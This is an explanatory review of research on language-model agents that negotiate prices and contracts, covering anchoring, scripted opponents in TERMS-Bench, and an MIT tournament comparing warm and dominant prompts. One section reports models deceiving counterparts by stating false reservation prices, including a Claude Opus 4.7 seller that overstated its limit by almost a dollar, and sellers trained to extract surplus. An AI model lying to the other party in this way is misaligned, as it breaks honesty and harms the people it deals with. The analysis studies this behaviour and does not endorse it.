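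The human negotiators had easier ways to reach the midpoint than inferring each other's position, which is the paper's explanation. The three comparable houses sold for between $124 and $125 per square foot, and at that rate this 1,846-square-foot house is worth about $230,000. The average of the buyer's target ($220,000) and the asking price ($240,000) is also $230,000. People also settled at the midpoint less reliably than the paper suggests. In the numbers-only condition, prices had a standard deviation of $10,400. Prices confined to a zone $10,000 wide cannot have a standard deviation above $5,000, so some pairs must have agreed on prices outside the zone, where one of them earned no bonus.

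In the second set of games, the team varied how much leverage each side had. A strong seller, for instance, was in no hurry and had other interested buyers, while a weak one needed to sell in a recession "come what may". Neither limit changed. With o4-mini, the strong seller got a median price of $226,300 and the weak seller got $235,000, the reverse of what leverage should produce. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios when the prompt included a description of the house and the comparable sales. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in five of them, so its *buyers* now gave up the whole zone. (These counts come from the paper's table. Its text gives three and four.)

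Removing the description of the house had a larger effect than most of the changes in leverage. GPT-4.1-mini's median prices ranged from $230,000 to $233,800 with the description and were $225,000 in every scenario without it. For this model, removing the description moved at least half the surplus from the seller to the buyer, even though it changed neither side's limit.

So the four models had no fixed tendency to concede as buyers or as sellers. They settled near whichever figures the prompt made prominent, often at the edge of the zone. The sample cannot support the paper's further claim that negotiating ability "does not improve with better models", because all four were small OpenAI models and the company has since released several stronger generations. Because each model played both sides, the results also cannot distinguish a weak seller from a strong buyer.

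### Knowing what the other side wants

When price is the only term, every concession is a loss to the party that makes it. Most real contracts have several terms, and conceding on one of them can be good strategy. A seller who doesn't care about a car's colour can give the buyer their preferred colour in return for a higher price, and both gain. To do this well, a negotiator has to know what the other side values and get something in return for it.

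Researchers at Salesforce tested whether models can. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, negotiate a car purchase with ten terms. Four terms are quantities (price, delivery date, down payment and the allowance for the buyer's old car). The other six are choices, such as vehicle type, interior and warranty. In each game, a program randomly weighted how much each side cared about each term. A contract's value to a party is the weighted sum over the terms, rescaled so that 0 is the party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

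The experiment varies which side receives a summary of what the other party wants: neither, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. Each of these four conditions has 100 games. The summary sorts the other party's wants into critical, important and flexible items. It comes with instructions to treat the critical items as leverage and never concede them without getting something in return.

The first two columns of results below are the published averages. These must cover only games that ended in a deal, because their standard errors are too small for averages that count impasses as zeros, which would add a dozen or more zeros per hundred games. The last two columns are the published averages multiplied by the deal rate, so that an impasse counts as zero.

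| Who is informed | Buyer, agreed deals | Seller, agreed deals | No deal | Buyer, all games | Seller, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the *buyer* got better deals. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than two, so the safe conclusion is that the seller gained nothing from its knowledge. A repetition with another open model, DeepSeek-R1, gave nearly the same gain for the buyer (0.070) and a smaller loss for the seller (0.016). In the Qwen games, failed negotiations also rose to 22%, and the buyer's advantage disappears when those failures count as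 zeros. The rise in failures did not recur with DeepSeek-R1.

Ignorance of the other side does not explain the result. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract the agents' beliefs about the other side from their private reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's top priorities and the direction of each preference with an accuracy above 0.7. This is a modest achievement, because an agent can score well by repeating the list in its instructions, but it shows that the agents used the information while planning their offers.

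The turn-level analysis looks at what happened next. For each new offer, the researchers compute two numbers. The first, c, is how far the offer moved towards what the agent believes the other side wants:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

Here d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of a term and −1 if it believes the other side wants less, and Δ is the change in that term on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over the terms the agent mentions in its reasoning. The second number, g, is the average movement on the agent's own top priorities, counted as positive when it favors the agent.

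Suppose a seller whose top three priorities are the price, the trade-in allowance and the delivery date cuts the price by 0.10 because it believes the buyer wants a lower one. Then c is 0.10 and g is −0.10/3, or about −0.03. If the same offer also reduces the trade-in allowance by 0.10, g rises to zero, and if the reduction is 0.20, g is positive. Conceding on a term outside the top three does not lower g. A negotiator who follows the advice in the prompt should therefore have a positive g on the turns where it concedes.

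The agents mostly conceded with little or no compensation. On turns with a concession, g was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had information about the other's preferences, that side tended to make the concessions with the weakest compensation. Sellers generally moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, so an accurate list of the buyer's wishes helped them decide what to grant. Qwen's buyers held back what they believed the seller wanted, but DeepSeek's buyers were accommodating, so the finding about sellers is more consistent across models than the one about buyers.

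Since g compares an agent's own successive offers, it does not capture a concession that the other side makes in return on the next turn. The final contracts suggest that such concessions were rare, at least on price. When the two sides wanted different vehicles, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the vehicle or the interior received about the same price (within $1,000) as sellers who did not.

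The team then tried to make the agents trade concessions by giving them a template. Before every offer, each agent had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". With both sides informed, the seller's average in agreed deals went from 0.440 to 0.463 and the buyer's from 0.725 to 0.696, differences of about one standard error. The contracts came no closer to efficiency, the point where neither side can gain without the other losing. The failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, but this is weak evidence of harm, because two runs of the same plain condition, with no information and no template, also differed, with failure rates of 13% and 5%.

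The template may have done so little because it covers only one turn. In one printed exchange, the buyer offers a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replies that it will include the accessories but needs the allowance to go back to $5,000. Each message contains a sensible trade, but the seller's cancels the buyer's. To benefit from asking for something in return for a concession, a negotiator has to insist on it after the other side replies.

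But the instructions also encouraged agents to settle. Every agent read that making a deal is important, that any deal above its walk-away point is better than no deal, and that it should seriously consider offers that seem reasonable. The walk-away point was the value of the worst contract an agent could sign, so almost any contract was above it. Buyers and sellers had the same advice, so it cannot explain why sellers conceded more, but it may well have made both sides less resistant.

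### How far the first price decides the last

Cosentino and colleagues also plotted the final price in 123 negotiations over a sedan against how much the buyer cared about price, how much the seller cared about it, and the first price that either side proposed. The two preference weights were only weakly related to the final price, while the first price was "a strong predictor". The text gives no coefficient for either relationship, so the comparison shows that the first price had the larger influence but not by how much.

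A correlation between first and last prices can overstate the influence of the opening offer when the bargainers' circumstances vary between games, as the sellers' costs did in the GPT-4 games of 2024. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows this problem with nine newer models bargaining over a supply contract. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the first and the final quantity was 0.911. But buyers facing high demand opened at about 78 units and those facing low demand at about 42, and the two groups would have ended with different quantities under any style of bargaining. The correlation was 0.349 among high-demand buyers alone and 0.310 among low-demand buyers. The correlation for the payment fell less, from 0.862 to 0.687 and 0.628 respectively.

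The car experiment is less vulnerable to this problem. All 123 negotiations concern the same type of vehicle, and the obvious confounder, how much each side cares about price, hardly predicted the outcome. The experiment has two other weaknesses. First, each agent's instructions sorted its preferences into three tiers, so two buyers with somewhat different price weights could read the same label and have no reason to behave differently. Second, the agents negotiated ten terms, and the program filled in any term that an offer left out with its value from the previous offer, so the price stayed the same until an agent deliberately changed it. Some of the first price's effect may come from this rule rather than from any influence on the model's judgement.

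If the first price does carry that much weight, a negotiator could benefit from opening with an extreme one. The other side responds by adjusting the figures on the table, rarely asks for anything in return, and is held back little by its own priorities. In the car game, the gain from price alone is limited because price made up only 17% of what the buyer cared about, so an aggressive opener would have to open high on the other terms as well. In the house game, a buyer who opened below $225,000 could have gained nothing against sellers who already sold at their minimum. Neither study tested such an opponent. In both, the models chose their own opening offers and always negotiated against copies of themselves.

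Two other experiments did vary the opening. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* had sellers open at either $550 or $520 for a camera and found that the higher opening generally led to higher final prices, though a $30 difference is a mild test. Prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 161 second-hand goods from a set of online bargaining dialogues and gave the seller and the buyer a target price each. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each model negotiated against itself 322 times per condition. The average agreed price can be expressed as a position between the two targets, where 0% is the buyer's target and 100% is the seller's.

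| Model | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

A one-sentence instruction moved the price by 26% to 44% of the distance between the buyer's and seller's targets, and GPT-4o's buyers paid almost exactly the seller's target. The warning recovered between a sixth and a half of the loss. All differences within each model were statistically significant.

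The instruction gave no figure, so each seller decided how far above its target to start. The instruction may also have made sellers slower to lower their prices afterwards. The buyers had a target but no maximum, so a buyer could pay the seller's full target price without breaking a limit. A firm ceiling might have stopped the buyers' concessions sooner. These averages cover only agreed prices, so they would overstate a high opener's earnings if some buyers walked away.

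Takenami and colleagues then kept the seller's model fixed and used two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ, as buyers. The seller's high opening offer influenced these buyers less. The team had also given every agent a random personality, from very agreeable to very disagreeable, and found no significant link between a buyer's personality and how much the seller's opening offer influenced it.

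## Opponents with a fixed strategy and opponents who lie

In most of the experiments on opening offers, a model bargained against a copy of itself, so a high price could result from a weak buyer or a strong seller. A scripted opponent removes this ambiguity. An experimenter who knows the opponent's reservation price, strategy and payoffs can also calculate what a better player would have earned against it.

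A known opponent also helps to distinguish three mistakes that can lead to the same price. Suppose again that a seller will take no less than 100 and a buyer will pay no more than 160. The seller falsely claims that it can't go below 145, and the buyer pays 150. The buyer was credulous if it believed the claim, since 150 would be a sensible price if the seller's limit were 145. It yielded to pressure if it still thought the limit was about 100 but gave way because the seller was insistent. It miscalculated if neither the claim nor the pressure affected it and it chose a bad price anyway, for example by bidding 150 when the seller had just asked for 140.

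To tell these apart, an experimenter can record the buyer's estimate of the seller's limit, change the seller's wording while keeping its prices the same, or tell the buyer the seller's real limit and see whether the buyer then negotiates better. The second test requires control over the seller, and the third requires knowing the seller's limit.

### Six programmed opponents

TERMS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses all three methods to some extent. In each negotiation, the program draws a private limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The model under test knows only its own limit and has to infer the rest from the program's prices and messages.

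After each offer from the model, the program accepts, walks away or makes a new offer. A new offer gives up a share of the distance between the program's last price and its limit:

share given up = base rate − c × m

Here m is the model's average concession over its last few moves, as a fraction of the public price range. The base rate rises with urgency and is lower for an aggressive stance. The coefficient c sets how strongly the program exploits a model that concedes. If c is 1 and the model has been moving by 10% of the price range per turn, the program gives up 10 percentage points less of its remaining room. The program also adds random noise to its prices.

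The six types of opponent use the same formulas with different coefficients and different messages.

| Type | c, when the stance is aggressive | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | Reflect the real stance |
| Taciturn | 1.0 | Neutral, whatever the stance |
| Expressive | 1.8 | Reflect the real stance |
| Strategic | 1.8 | Neutral, whatever the stance |
| Stochastic | 1.4 | Only loosely related to the stance |
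| Adversarial | 2.6 | Mostly negative and pressing |

The Adversarial type is the toughest, and 80% of its opponents have an aggressive stance. None of the six opponent types has a rule for lying about its limit. The Taciturn and Strategic types come closest to deception, because their neutral messages conceal their stance. TERMS-Bench therefore mainly tests how models handle pressure and calculation, and provides little evidence about how they respond to false claims.

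### A negotiation with the toughest type

The following invented negotiation uses the program's rules. Prices can range from 0 to 100, and there are ten rounds. An aggressive seller of the Adversarial type has a limit of 40 and opens at 80. The buyer's limit is 70. The example assumes a base rate of 30%, omits the random noise and assumes that the seller declines every bid.

| Round | Hasty buyer bids | Seller replies | Steady buyer bids | Seller replies |
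|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 68.0 | 20 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 59.6 | 25 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 59.6 | 30 | 56.3 |
| 4 | 55 | 59.6 | 35 | 53.5 |
| 5 | Accepts 59.6 | | 40 | 51.2 |
| 6 | | | 45 | 49.3 |
| 7 | | | Accepts 49.3 | |

In the first two rounds, the seller has no completed concession to react to, so it gives up 30% of its remaining room each time. In round three, it reacts to the first buyer's jump from 20 to 35. That jump is 15% of the price range, and 2.6 times 15% is 39%, which is more than the base rate, so the seller stops conceding. The buyer raises its bid twice more while the seller stays at 59.6, then accepts that price, which gives it 35% of the surplus.

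The second buyer moves by 5 units a turn, which lowers the seller's concession rate by only 13 percentage points. The seller keeps giving up 17% of its remaining room, and this buyer ends with 69% of the surplus. Against a conciliatory seller of the Candid type, for which c is 0.3, the first buyer's jump would have lowered the rate from 30% to 25.5%.

Each price comes with a message, usually a hostile one pressing the buyer to concede. The message never changes the price. If the buyer responds with a larger concession, it triggers the penalty in the formula, so yielding to pressure makes this seller tougher.

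Small steps also make a deal less likely, because the program treats any move of less than a tenth of the price range as rigid, and an aggressive seller of this type is less likely to accept a rigid buyer's bid. By round four, the steady buyer's history has multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 0.27, compared with 0.71 for the hasty buyer. In an actual run, the seller might have accepted the hasty buyer's bid of 50, which would have given that buyer two thirds of the surplus.

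From round five, the seller may also walk away from any bid below its limit. In that round, the risk is about 5% for a bid of 35 and 82% for a bid of 20. The steady buyer reached 40 just in time to avoid this risk, though it had no access to that information.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the program. If a buyer bid 40 in every round, the seller would never have a concession to punish and would keep lowering its own price, reaching 41.6 after nine replies. The buyer could then accept and get about 95% of the surplus. Some participants in the factory experiment by Mertes and colleagues got angry or concluded that the other side wasn't serious. The program does neither, so holding firm is likely to work better against it than against people.

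### The best available play and what models earned

Zhang and colleagues know every rule the opponent follows, so they can compute a reference player by working backwards from the last round. At each point, this player chooses whether to accept, leave or name a particular price, based on which option has the highest expected surplus given what it can infer about the opponent.

The team tested 13 models, each on the same 1,800 negotiations. Results for some of the models and for two mechanical rules are below. The belief error combines mistakes about the opponent's limit, urgency and stance, so lower is better.

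| | Average surplus, impasses as zero | Share of the reference player's surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 76.8% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 72.9% | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 69.5% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 66.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 65.9% | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 22.2% | 0.251 |
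| Rule that concedes 30% of its room | 38.7% | 42.7% | |
| Rule that concedes 1% of its room | 27.3% | 31.3% | |

The reference player's share of the surplus is about 90% (the first column divided by the second). By that standard every model conceded too much, though all except GPT-4o-mini took more than half. A developer could therefore accurately call Claude Opus 4.6 tough by the midpoint benchmark and soft by the rational benchmark.

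To do well, a negotiator that concedes little must also judge when to accept an offer. The rule that gave up 1% of its room per offer earned less than the rule that gave up 30%. The 1% rule's own offers hardly moved, so it probably closed most of its deals by accepting the program's price too early.

TERMS-Bench sorts failures into four groups: capturing too little surplus, agreeing or leaving at the wrong time, holding wrong beliefs about the opponent, and breaking rules. The models almost never agreed to a deal when no price suited both sides. Each played 600 such negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus made the only false agreement. In the 2024 games of Bianchi and colleagues, models often traded when they should have walked away. But the older GPT-4o-mini also made no false agreements in TERMS-Bench, so the improvement may come as much from clearer instructions and a more disciplined opponent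 as from better models.

The accuracy of a model's beliefs was only loosely related to its earnings. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but earned a middling surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs and earned more than Grok. The error in every leading model's beliefs stayed level or grew over ten rounds, mostly because of mistakes about the opponent's stance.

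### Pressure, information and control

The benchmark can isolate the effect of wording on a model. Candid and Taciturn opponents set prices by the same rule and differ only in whether their messages reveal their stance, and the same is true of Expressive and Strategic opponents. All 13 models earned less when the messages were informative, even though extra information should help a negotiator or at least do no harm. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine of the 13 models.

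Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led models to concede too much and pressing messages made them brittle. The comparison supports the broader claim that wording cost the models money, but it combines friendly, neutral and hostile opponents, so it can't show how much of the loss came from pressure. The effect shrank for all eleven models that the team retested with real products and price histories from Amazon. The median improvement was 4 percentage points, which would cancel the original loss for many of them. Models apparently rely less on the other side's tone when they can see a market price.

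Most models earned least against the Adversarial type. That alone is weak evidence that they yielded, because this type bargains harder on price as well as sending harsher messages, and even a perfect player might earn less against it.

To find out whether better information would help, the team replayed negotiations, first giving the model the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, based on everything that had happened so far, and then telling it the traits outright. They expressed each improvement as a share of the gap between the model's ordinary result and the reference player's. They called the rest of the gap a failure of control, meaning that the model knew the relevant facts and still played badly. The three shares add up to 100%.

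| | Gained from correct probabilities | Gained from the revealed traits | Remaining gap (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini mostly miscalculated. Even when it knew the opponent's limit, it recovered almost none of the gap. In a separate test where merchants had to work out their profit from resale value and costs, it walked away from 66% of negotiations and lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed.

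Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, by contrast, closed the gap once they knew the opponent's real limit, and Claude beat the reference player. Claude could do this because the reference player has to infer the opponent's traits and uses a simplified grid of possible values. The two models seem to have conceded largely because they did not know how much further the opponent would go, since a model that simply gave in to insistent opponents should have kept doing so after learning their limits. Correct probabilities helped them modestly, which suggests that they found it hard to act on a range of possible limits, even an accurate one.

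### Stubborn players in a mixed population

The simplest scripted opponent never changes its demand. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) describes a test of GPT-3.5 against such an opponent in a game where several players bid for shares of a pot of gold. One player always bid 91, which left only one unit for each of the others. The GPT-3.5 players lowered their bids over time. In a game where players pay into a common fund, they similarly raised their contributions to make up for a player who never contributed.

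Lowering a bid against a player who will never move is the right response, because otherwise the bidder gets nothing. The danger is that an opponent who can predict this response has a reason to be stubborn. Whether stubbornness benefits the opponent then depends on the other players in the population.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, studies bargaining among nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple heuristics. Pairs divided a set of items that the two sides valued differently. The team treated the choice of negotiator as a game itself, called a meta-game. They estimated what each negotiator earned against every other, then looked for equilibria, mixtures of negotiators in which nobody would gain by switching to a different one.

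One of the heuristics was a rigid strategy called Tough. In an earlier bargaining study, *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a strategy of the same name never accepts an offer and always proposes a division that maximizes its own payoff. Its counterpart, Soft, accepts every offer. Tough's proposals can still leave the other side with something, because Tough can maximize its payoff without taking items it doesn't value.

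According to Smithline and colleagues, Gemini and Claude models had systematic weaknesses against Tough. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and had the best balance of total value and fairness. The models made fewer blatant mistakes when their prompts included more strategic advice, so some of the weakness came from not knowing how to play the game. All of these models are now several generations old.

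That result does not make Tough a good choice in every population. Suppose ordinary negotiators split a value of 10 evenly, while a stubborn player demands 8 and two stubborn players get nothing from each other. If ordinary players always give in, a lone stubborn player earns 8 while ordinary players earn 5 from each other. As stubborn players spread, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears once they make up 60% of the population. If ordinary players refuse the 8–2 split half the time, a stubborn player averages at most 4 and never does better than an ordinary player. Stubbornness is therefore an advantage only while stubborn players are not too common and most of the others accept bad offers.

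*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, listed for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measures the same kind of weakness more directly. Its measure of exploitability compares a model's results with those of a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, and with the model's results against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, followed anchors and were vulnerable to strategic pressure.

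The games in that study are auctions, markets and public goods games, so the findings do not transfer directly to haggling between two parties. In an auction, a bidder can over-concede by miscalculating and bidding too much, even if no opponent has pressed it or lied to it. Suppose two bidders in a sealed auction have values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. A bidder with a value of 80 who bids 40 wins 80% of the time and gains 40 when it wins, or 32 on average. If it bids 50, it always wins but gains only 30, which is 2 less than the average gain from bidding 40.

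### False claims about reservation prices

None of these opponents is designed to state a false limit. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied bargaining in which one side had a private limit it could lie about. Each of five models negotiated against itself over groceries such as rice, bread and bananas. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, they traded at the midpoint.

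The team varied whether both sides, one side or neither knew the other's limit. A side that didn't know the other's exact limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 games in each condition. Economic theory predicts that a side that knows both limits will take most of the surplus from one that doesn't. GPT-5.2, given both limits, then read the transcripts and rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

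| | Uninformed buyer's surplus | Buyer's credulity | Uninformed seller's surplus | Seller's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.58 | 68% | 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 2.28 | 64% | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 2.25 | 62% | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 2.31 | 67% | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 2.48 | 64% | 2.69 |

The uninformed side did better in every case and lost no money relative to an even split, even though the informed side misled it (honesty scores were between 1.0 and 1.3) and it was slightly more trusting than neutral. The researchers rated credulity on a scale instead of counting the false claims a model believed, so the study doesn't show how often lies succeeded.

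Miceli-Barone and colleagues give two explanations for the lopsided prices. The more plausible one is that the informed side gave way towards the uninformed side's opening price, and a short calculation shows how this could happen. In one passage, they instead attribute the prices to the combination of deceptive and credulous agents, which can't be right because the prices favoured the side that was being misled.

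For example, a rice seller might have a limit of $1.65 and a buyer a limit of $2.55, the averages of the two ranges. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.55. A buyer who knows only the seller's range may open at the bottom of it, at $1.20, well below the seller's real limit. If they then split the difference, the price is about $1.88 and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus. With the roles reversed, an uninformed seller opens at $3.00, an informed buyer opens at $1.65, and the seller gets 75%. When both sides know each other's limits or neither does, splitting the difference divides the surplus evenly, which is close to what most of the models did.

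On this account, the informed side did worse because its knowledge led it to make a more moderate opening offer. The uninformed side took between 58% and 70%, somewhat less than calculated. False claims could explain the difference, but so could many other things, and no model played against an honest informed opponent for comparison.

One game between two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, played over a loaf of bread, shows how hard it is to trace the effect of a lie. The seller's limit was $1.32 and the buyer's was $2.64, and neither knew the other's. The buyer opened at $1.50 and the seller at $3.20. In the second round, the buyer offered $1.75 and said it could get a loaf elsewhere for under $2.65, which nearly revealed its limit. The seller came down to $2.85 and said that $1.50 barely covered its flour and time, although $1.50 was above its limit. In the fourth round, the seller claimed it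 could not go below $2.30, and the two traded at that price. The seller took 74% of the surplus.

The last claim overstated the seller's limit by almost a dollar, and the judge gave the seller the lowest honesty score. But the claim can't have caused the deal, because both sides submitted their prices at the same time. A trade at exactly $2.30 means the buyer had bid $2.30 before it could read the message. The earlier remark about flour, the high opening price, or the buyer's own disclosure may have influenced the buyer.

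The credulity scale adds to the difficulty because it mixes credulity with yielding. A score of 1 describes a party that is distrustful and ruthlessly pursues its own interest, and a score of 3 describes one that tends to trust and does not push back. A buyer who believed nothing but conceded under pressure could easily get a 3. A better test would ask the buyer to estimate the seller's limit before and after a false claim. Agents in TERMS-Bench make this kind of estimate after each round.

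### When the buyer pays more than its own limit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained two sellers to maximize their own surplus, using different versions of reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Each seller then negotiated with a buyer that was an unmodified copy of the same model. In the condition used for training, the seller knew both sides' limits and the buyer knew only its own.

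| Change compared with an untrained seller | Milder seller | Harsher seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's surplus, as a share of the zone | −0.51 | −0.66 |
| Seller's surplus, as a share of the zone | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| Deal rate, in percentage points | −13 | −28 |
| Buyer's credulity score | +0.46 | +0.02 |

The harsher seller harmed the buyer more than the other seller did, but it gained less because more of its negotiations failed. It also had almost no effect on the buyer's credulity score. If misplaced trust were the main cause of the buyer's losses, the harsher seller should have raised that score at least as much as the other seller did.

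The prices suggest a different failure. On average, the harsher seller's deals closed slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. A false claim about the seller's costs can make a high price look unavoidable, but the buyer's instructions state that it can always buy elsewhere at its limit, so a higher price isn't worth paying whatever the seller's costs are.

The untrained model made similar mistakes without a tough opponent. In one game over a bag of salt, the buyer bid its limit of $6.17 in the first round. The seller had asked for only $5.50, so they traded at $5.84. After a different round of training, in which one model learned to play both roles, the seller opened at $7.00 for the same salt and the two agreed on $6.50. The messages in both games were bland remarks about finding a fair price, with little pressure or persuasion. The most likely explanation is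 that this small model, which ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, followed the seller's figures without checking them against its own limit.

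## Ruthless and warm agents in a tournament of 180,000 negotiations

The harsher seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained lost much of its advantage through failed negotiations, but every buyer it faced was a copy of the same small model with the same instructions. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT and Johns Hopkins University tested ruthless agents against a far more varied population by holding an international competition in which people wrote the agents' instructions. They published the results in PNAS in 2026 as *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, but in three of the four scenarios they earned less from each deal. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where Curhan teaches, gave a more one-sided summary, announcing that warm and kind agents had consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones.

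### Entrants, agents and scenarios

The competition had 278 entrants from more than 40 countries. Each wrote a prompt for an agent that had to play either side in scenarios the entrant had not seen. Entrants could practise by running their prompts against each other in simpler negotiations, such as the sale of a used lamp. The researchers then added a standard introduction before each submitted prompt and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was cheap and followed complex prompts closely in pilot tests. They kept the model's randomness low so that differences in results would come mainly from the prompts.

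In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in each scenario, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. (The paper describes one meeting per pair, but its counts correspond to two, presumably so that each agent could play both roles.)

In the chair scenario, the seller could sell to a furniture store for $40 and the buyer could buy a similar chair from a store for $120. These outside options set the two reservation prices, so the bargaining zone was $80 wide with a midpoint of $80. The two contracts had several terms, each worth different numbers of points to the two sides, and an agent could earn up to 3,500 points. If the sides did not agree, each got 500 points.

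The researchers compared four outcomes:

- whether the agents reached a deal
- the value an agent claimed, which was its gain over its outside option in the two sales (zero after an impasse) and its points in the contracts
- the value the two agents created, which was the sum of their points and applied only to the contracts
- the other agent's subjective rating of the negotiation, from a questionnaire designed for people that covers fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process

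An AI agent filled in the questionnaire, so the ratings are only a stand-in for human feelings. As a check, the team had a model read transcripts of negotiations by 228 people and answer as each person would. Its ratings correlated with the people's own at 0.58, so the two sets shared about a third of their variation.

### The effects of warmth and dominance

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, scored every prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasized warmth and, separately, dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an interest in the other side's needs, and dominance meant assertiveness and the pursuit of one's own interests. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

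The definition of dominance included advice on opening offers, outside options and counteroffers, so a prompt could score high without being ruthless. Prompts called "The Art of the Deal" and "Therapist 2.0" both scored high for dominance, at 100 and 85, but their warmth scores were 0 and 95.

The scores are also based on the prompt an entrant wrote, and an agent may not behave as its prompt suggests. The prompt for an agent called "Loser" told it only to be the worst negotiator possible, and it scored 0 on both scales. But in its published game, it asked $200 for the chair, never lowered its price, and told the buyer it would otherwise take $40 from the store, and the buyer left without a deal.

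To estimate the effects, the team fitted a linear regression for each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Here β₁ is the difference associated with one more point of warmth at the same level of dominance, and β₂ is the equivalent for dominance. For deals, the formula gives the log odds. The table below shows the difference associated with 50 more points on either scale. The ranges extend two standard errors on each side, roughly a 95% interval. The figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

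| Scenario and trait | Odds of a deal | Agent's own result | Joint result | Other side's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, warmth | × 2.7 (2.2 to 3.3) | +$6 ± 2 | | +0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Table, dominance | × 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | −$1 ± 2 | | −0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Chair, warmth | × 1.6 (1.5 to 1.8) | +$3 ± 2 | | +0.25 ± 0.1 |
| Chair, dominance | × 1.2 (0.95 to 1.4) | +$3 ± 2 | | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Employment, warmth | × 1.6 (1.5 to 1.8) | +112 ± 47 points | +338 ± 109 points | +0.5 ± 0.1 |
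| Employment, dominance | × 0.95 (0.8 to 1.2) | +26 ± 52 points | −26 ± 153 points | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Rental, warmth | × 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0) | +226 ± 55 points | +522 ± 171 points | +0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Rental, dominance | × 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | −17 ± 70 points | −96 ± 251 points | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

Warm agents did better on every outcome in every scenario. In the chair negotiations, 68% of games ended in a deal on average, and multiplying the odds of a deal by 1.6 would raise that rate to about 78%. Dominance clearly improved only the value claimed for the chair, and it did not reliably change an agent's deal rate in any of these regressions.

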